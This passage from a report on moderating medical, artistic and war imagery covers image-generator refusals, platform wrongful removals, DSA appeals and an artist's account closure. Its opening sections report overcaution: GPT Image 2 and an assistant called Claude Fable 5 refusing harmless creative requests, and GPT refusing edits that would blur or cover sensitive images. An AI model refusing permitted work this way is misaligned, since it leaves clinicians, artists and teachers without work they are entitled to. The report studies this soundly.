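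GPT Image 2 still refuses some requests by mistake. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, it refused to draw a game map of an escape from a mental hospital. The assistant Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative requests in the same test because its filter misclassified them as cyber misuse. Some of the refused requests succeeded when the researchers retried them, so a single refusal doesn't always reflect a fixed rule.

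None of these newer tests focused on clinical diagrams, classical nudes or war scenes. The closest evidence for assistants is the urology test described earlier, which had them interpret pictures rather than generate new ones.

### Editing a picture that already exists

When a user uploads a picture, the decision is more like ordinary moderation because the system has an image to examine. Yang and colleagues tested this in a paper published in November 2026, using 660 images from a public collection. Half were labelled safe and half unsafe, across 11 categories such as violence and sex. Within each category, they chose the safe images that OpenAI's moderation tool scored lowest for risk and the unsafe ones it scored highest. The "safe" label therefore doesn't identify medical or artistic images. The sexual category includes nudity, with no exception for medicine or art, although the selected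 unsafe images were probably more explicit than a typical clinical photograph.

Each image came with the same nine requests:

- three neutral edits, such as adjusting the brightness
- three that would reduce harm, such as blurring sensitive details
- three that would increase it, such as adding unsafe elements

In the sexual category, gpt-image-1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT, allowed 60.4% of the edits to safe images and 14.8% of the edits to unsafe ones. A third of the requested edits to safe images were harmful, so a perfect system would have allowed only 66.7%. If GPT allowed harmful edits here as often as it did for safe images in general (18.5%), it allowed about 81% of the harmless ones.

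The second figure is more worrying. GPT accepted 40 of 270 edit requests, and 90 of the 270 asked it to blur or cover something or make the image safer, so it must have refused at least 50 of those 90. A clinic trying to hide a patient's face in a teaching photograph could meet the same refusal. There is a case for rejecting an explicit upload outright, since it may show someone who never consented, but covering that person up does them no further harm.

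In other categories, the picture itself affected the systems' decisions much less. Across all 11 categories, GPT allowed 77.6% of neutral edits to unsafe images, and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image allowed 75.8%. The systems are probably more likely to edit a graphic war photograph than a nude. They also refused more often when a harmless picture had a sensitive theme. The published rates imply that GPT blocked about 7% of harmless edits to the safe images in the test, but only 0.7% of such edits to a separate set of ordinary photographs. For Gemini, the figures were about 11% and 3.6%.

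### Should making a picture have stricter rules than showing one?

Riccio and colleagues point out that Google's image search returned thousands of results for every prompt in their audit, and that users could switch off its filter for explicit pictures. But a generator makes a new picture instead of showing one that someone else made, so the company that runs it is more directly responsible for the result. Investigators lost evidence when YouTube deleted footage from Syria, whereas refusing to generate a picture of an air strike destroys no evidence. A realistic generated picture could also make people doubt the real footage.

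The argument is strongest for pictures of real people. A fake nude can humiliate the person it appears to show, even if the user says it is for an art project and never meant to publish it. OpenAI says the main new danger of ChatGPT Images 2.5 is more convincing fakes of real people and events. A company can't tell from a request whether the person shown agreed, and it can't take the picture back once the user has downloaded it.

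Artists say that refusals and stereotypes shape what they can make. In de Groote and Riccio's study, one participant wanted a respectful picture of an Islamic religious figure but avoided the word "prophet" for fear of getting a caricature. Others tried many times to correct pictures that were too polished or too sexual. Most of their trouble came from stereotypes rather than blocked requests, so the study is better evidence that image generators create extra work for artists than that they censor them. Riccio and colleagues add that refusing to show childbirth or breastfeeding can strengthen the taboos around them.

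Teachers, at least in medicine, have a further argument for allowing these requests. A generated diagram of a breast or a wound needs no patient, so it avoids the consent problem of clinical photographs. It could also show a condition on a skin colour that the textbook leaves out. The teacher would have to check the anatomy, because the 2024 generators drew childbirth so badly, but that doesn't justify refusing the request.

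Strict rules about how a picture looks can also miss the harm it does. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 generators 669 requests for pictures that were harmful because of their use, such as a cheerful cartoon poster with dangerous advice about medicines. The generators refused an average of 2.45%. The team then tested programs that check finished pictures, and LlavaGuard caught 1.6% of a sample of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 caught 90.8% when prompted with separate questions about the content, the harm and whether the context made it harmless, and it wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless pictures.

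Strict rules are therefore much better justified for realistic pictures of identifiable people than for nudity or blood in general. A generator could let adults make drawn nudes that don't depict a real person and still refuse to undress someone in an uploaded photograph, whatever purpose the user gives.

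## How much legitimate material is removed, and what can its owners do?

If an image generator refuses an artist's prompt, the artist can reword it or try another generator. When a platform removes a post, the post's owner loses published material, sometimes along with an account and its followers, and has to persuade the platform to restore it.

Nobody has counted how many of the pictures that platforms remove are legitimate medical, artistic, news or teaching images. The closest figure is Meta's estimate of its wrongful removals of every kind. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that staff measure precision for each rule, or for a broader group of posts if they have too few samples. They use it to estimate how many removals under each rule were wrong, then add up the results. If Meta removed 10 million posts under one rule with 95% precision and 1 million under another with 60%,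 the total would be 500,000 + 400,000 = 900,000 wrongful removals. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta's estimates were more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

Many of those posts may have been unrelated to nudity or violence, since Meta acts on hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam on Facebook alone. The method suggests that Meta has a precision estimate for nudity, but its enforcement page on nudity lists only prevalence, removals, the share found before a user reported it, appeals and restorations. Even a precision figure for nudity wouldn't show how many of the images were from anatomy lectures and how many were holiday photographs.

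### What the published figures can show

The nudity figures in Meta's EU filing, given earlier, allow a rough estimate of wrongful removals on Facebook. Users appealed about 14% of the 2.9 million removals in the first half of 2025, and the number of posts Meta restored was equal to about 7.6% of the removals. If all the removals that users didn't appeal were correct, roughly 220,000 were wrong. If those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total was about 1.6 million.

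The lower figure is probably closer, because someone who knowingly posted pornography has little reason to appeal. But a user may also give up on a legitimate picture because the notice is confusing or the picture is no longer timely. Neither figure is a strict limit, since Meta doesn't allow appeals where it sees extreme safety concerns and restores some posts without an appeal, sometimes because circumstances have changed rather than because the removal was a mistake. The restored posts are therefore not a random sample of removed ones.

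Meta's prevalence figure estimates how much violating material people see, so it measures missed violations rather than wrongful removals. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, prevalence for graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. A platform could reduce prevalence by deleting every war photograph, so a lower figure would not necessarily be better for journalists.

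Prevalence can also change because Meta measures it differently. Meta said that increases in nudity and graphic content in the third quarter of 2025 came largely from changes in how reviewers labelled samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) then announced that Meta was starting to use AI for these measurements and that its next reports would reflect this. Meta credits language models for the later fall in nudity on Facebook, but some of that fall could come from the new way of measuring.

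Averages over a quarter or half-year can also hide a bad week. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period. TikTok's 93.8% figure for automated handling in the EU, mentioned earlier, measures how rarely a person looked at violating content, but not how often the software was right.

### Reasons, appeals and outside review

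When a platform restricts a post or account in the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to give the user a statement of reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. The user can do so through the platform's internal appeals system, an out-of-court settlement body or a court. National regulators certify the settlement bodies, which are independent and usually free for users because platforms pay the costs. Platforms must engage with these bodies' decisions in good faith but don't have to follow them.

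Internal appeals settle by far the most cases. The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. It presents these nearly 50 million reversals as a success for users, which they are, but they are also decisions that platforms made and later withdrew. The figures cover all kinds of content and accounts, so they don't show how often decisions about pictures are reversed.

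In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, which limits what many appeals can achieve. An art photographer whose nude shows a nipple may get a careful, independent review and still lose because the picture breaks Meta's rule.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the best recent figures on outside review, covering April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 fell within its scope. It made roughly 10,300 decisions, 88% of them in the user's favour. But in 7,378 cases the centre decided for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. When it could examine the content, it overruled the platform 59% of the time.

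The rates for nudity and graphic content, leaving out default decisions, were:

| Dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity removed | 229 | 48% |
| Nudity left up | 18 | 61% |
| Graphic content removed | 14 | 43% |
| Graphic content left up | 18 | 56% |

Only the first row has enough cases to be informative. With 14 cases, the underlying rate for removed graphic content could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

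Platforms could be wrong in far fewer than 48% of their nudity removals if wronged users complain more often than others. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 removals are wrong, close to Meta's overall rate, and that 30% of the wronged users complain but only 3% of the others do. About 27 people from each group would complain. A settlement body that made no mistakes would then overrule the platform in half of these cases, although only 9% of the removals were wrong. The other 63 wronged users would not appear in its figures.

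The centre overruled 55% of the removals it reviewed from Facebook, 49% from TikTok and 47% from Instagram. These rates cover removals under any of the platforms' rules, and the TikTok figure comes from only 83 cases. For YouTube, the centre gives a rate only for content the platform left up, where it overruled the platform in 53% of 227 cases.

A Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes complained in December 2025 after Facebook removed a photograph in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. Nobody had to judge the photographer's purpose to correct this mistake, because the blurring was visible.

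### Winning by default

A default decision gives the user a win without establishing whether the platform was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) says the centre began issuing default decisions because some platforms weren't sharing the content it needed. These decisions soon distorted the headline figures. The centre ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, but RTÉ reports that about two-thirds of those wins were defaults.

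Platforms give various reasons for not sending content. YouTube said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The concern was reasonable because a disputed picture can show a patient or an identifiable victim. The two sides have since signed a data-sharing agreement. When an account suspension is disputed, platforms sometimes say they can't find the post that led to it, or send only the user's profile text. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them.

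User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, had similar trouble in 2025. It received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo et al., 2026) reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. However, where a platform should have supplied restricted content, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, nearly all in the user's favour. In cases with a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time. This figure is a better measure of the platforms' decisions, although it covers only users who chose to complain. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in platforms taking the system seriously.

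User Rights also tracked what happened after its decisions. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and 53% against LinkedIn, but in less than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms. Some of these successes came before User Rights had to rule, when a platform saw the user's explanation and reversed itself. Such reversals made up 35.8% of completed cases overall, more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. This stage could be especially useful for pictures, because the platform receives context that its classifier may never have had.

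### Emma Shapiro's account

Emma Shapiro, an American artist and journalist who lives in Spain, began a project called Exposure Therapy in 2017 to protest against rules that treat female nipples as pornographic and male ones as harmless. Women and others who present as female send in photographs of their nipples, and Shapiro turns these into stickers for people to put up in public.

Late in 2025, Meta suspended the project's Instagram account, @nipeople, after Shapiro posted a short video of a metal pole covered in the stickers. She appealed, and the next day, 8 December, Meta closed the account permanently. Dawson (2026), in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*, reports that Meta gave "account integrity", not nudity, as its reason.

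Shapiro's representatives, Avant-Garde Lawyers, say the notice didn't identify any conduct normally associated with that rule, such as spam, impersonation or attempts to evade enforcement. They also say Instagram's one-click appeal didn't let her give reasons, context or evidence. Meta didn't respond to Dawson's request for comment.

The timing makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the stickers led to the suspension. Nobody outside Meta knows whether software or a person made the decision. If nudity was the real reason, Shapiro might have argued that the video fell under Meta's exception for protest, but she couldn't effectively argue that against an unexplained finding about account integrity.

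Her lawyers have taken the dispute to User Rights, which confirmed on 25 June 2026 that it had asked Meta for information. They have also complained to Spain's regulator, the Comisión Nacional de los Mercados y la Competencia (CNMC), that Meta broke the DSA by giving unclear reasons, offering no effective appeal and imposing a disproportionate penalty. At the end of July, they were still waiting for an update from User Rights and an initial assessment from the CNMC. No outcome in either case seems to have become public since.

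User Rights' record with Meta suggests that a decision in Shapiro's favour might not restore the account. A regulator has more power but may take few cases. Germany's regulator received 2,033 DSA complaints in 2025 and opened 26 proceedings, according to PPC Land's *Germany's DSA enforcer*. It sent another 237 complaints to Ireland, where Meta and several other large platforms have their European companies. Spain's regulator may have to send Shapiro's complaint there too. Irish officials have already received a complaint from GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, alleging that Instagram breaches the duty to give reasons.

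In Bits of Freedom's *Letter to Meta* (2026), a Dutch coalition that includes Queer Gallery and the art organisation No Limits! Art Castle makes similar complaints about accounts. It demands that a person confirm a violation before Meta blocks an account, and it asks which rules its members supposedly broke and whether a machine made the decision. The Oversight Board has agreed to conduct its first review of Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

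Prominent users at least tend to get an explanation. In autumn 2026 Meta's platforms restricted the No Kings protest coalition, a candidate for the US Senate and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time.

### The pressure to remove more

American courts have made it much more expensive for platforms to fail to protect children, while European law raises the cost of wrongful removals somewhat. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designs that had addicted and harmed a young woman. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child exploitation in its messaging features.

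The sums are large even for Meta. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has set aside an undisclosed amount for that penalty. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports a separate $9.89 billion charge for an August agreement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. By contrast, a wrongful removal that reaches a settlement body usually costs Meta little more than a fee.

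Under the threshold formula given earlier, a platform that comes to see missed violations as more harmful should remove posts at a lower probability of a violation. It would then remove more legitimate pictures, even though neither the pictures nor the rules had changed.

Shapiro (2026) makes the case against the verdicts in *Meta and YouTube's recent losses in youth social media addiction cases*. She explains that American law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the plaintiffs sued over features such as autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling. She cites the writer Mike Masnick, who asks readers to imagine a feed with all of those features that shows only drying paint. If that feed wouldn't harm anyone, Masnick argues, the harm must come from the content and not the design. Companies would then have a reason to protect themselves by restricting what users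 can post.

The example shows that a harmful design needs content people want to watch. Endless scrolling might still make the same videos harder to stop watching, so the example doesn't show that design adds nothing. Shapiro's warning about art is a prediction about how companies will respond to the verdicts. Meta closed her account three months before them, so the closure can't be evidence for her prediction.

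The harms behind this pressure are serious. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house in the last quarter of 2025. A company can act on such material without becoming stricter about adults' mastectomy photographs, but only if its systems can tell the two apart.

Age checks are less drastic than removal. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services to use them to keep children away from pornography. If a cautious service puts a painted nude or a war photograph behind the same check, only adults willing to show identification or have their faces scanned can see it. The platform doesn't count this as a removal, because the picture stays online.

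### What appeals don't recover

Users can't easily appeal a decision the platform never told them about. The DSA covers reduced visibility as well as removal, but an artist whose audience shrinks may not know whether the platform demoted the work or people lost interest. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about demotion and warning screens only in March 2026, so its figures for the year contain almost nothing about them. It doesn't accept disputes about suspected child sexual abuse material, which excludes parents like the two fathers whom Google reported over medical photographs.

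Delay can make a successful appeal much less useful, as it did for the Pink October post. The centre took 65 days on average to decide a case, so a charity that complained on 1 October would typically get a decision on 5 December. Statistics on restored posts count such a case the same as a post restored within an hour.

Some people respond by changing what they publish. The Czech photographer had already blurred part of the work to satisfy Meta, and many respondents to the CensHERship survey censor their own posts. Such self-censorship can make a platform's record look better. If a photographer who used to lose ten legitimate pictures a year stops posting nudes, the platform wrongly removes ten fewer pictures a year without having improved its rules or classifier.
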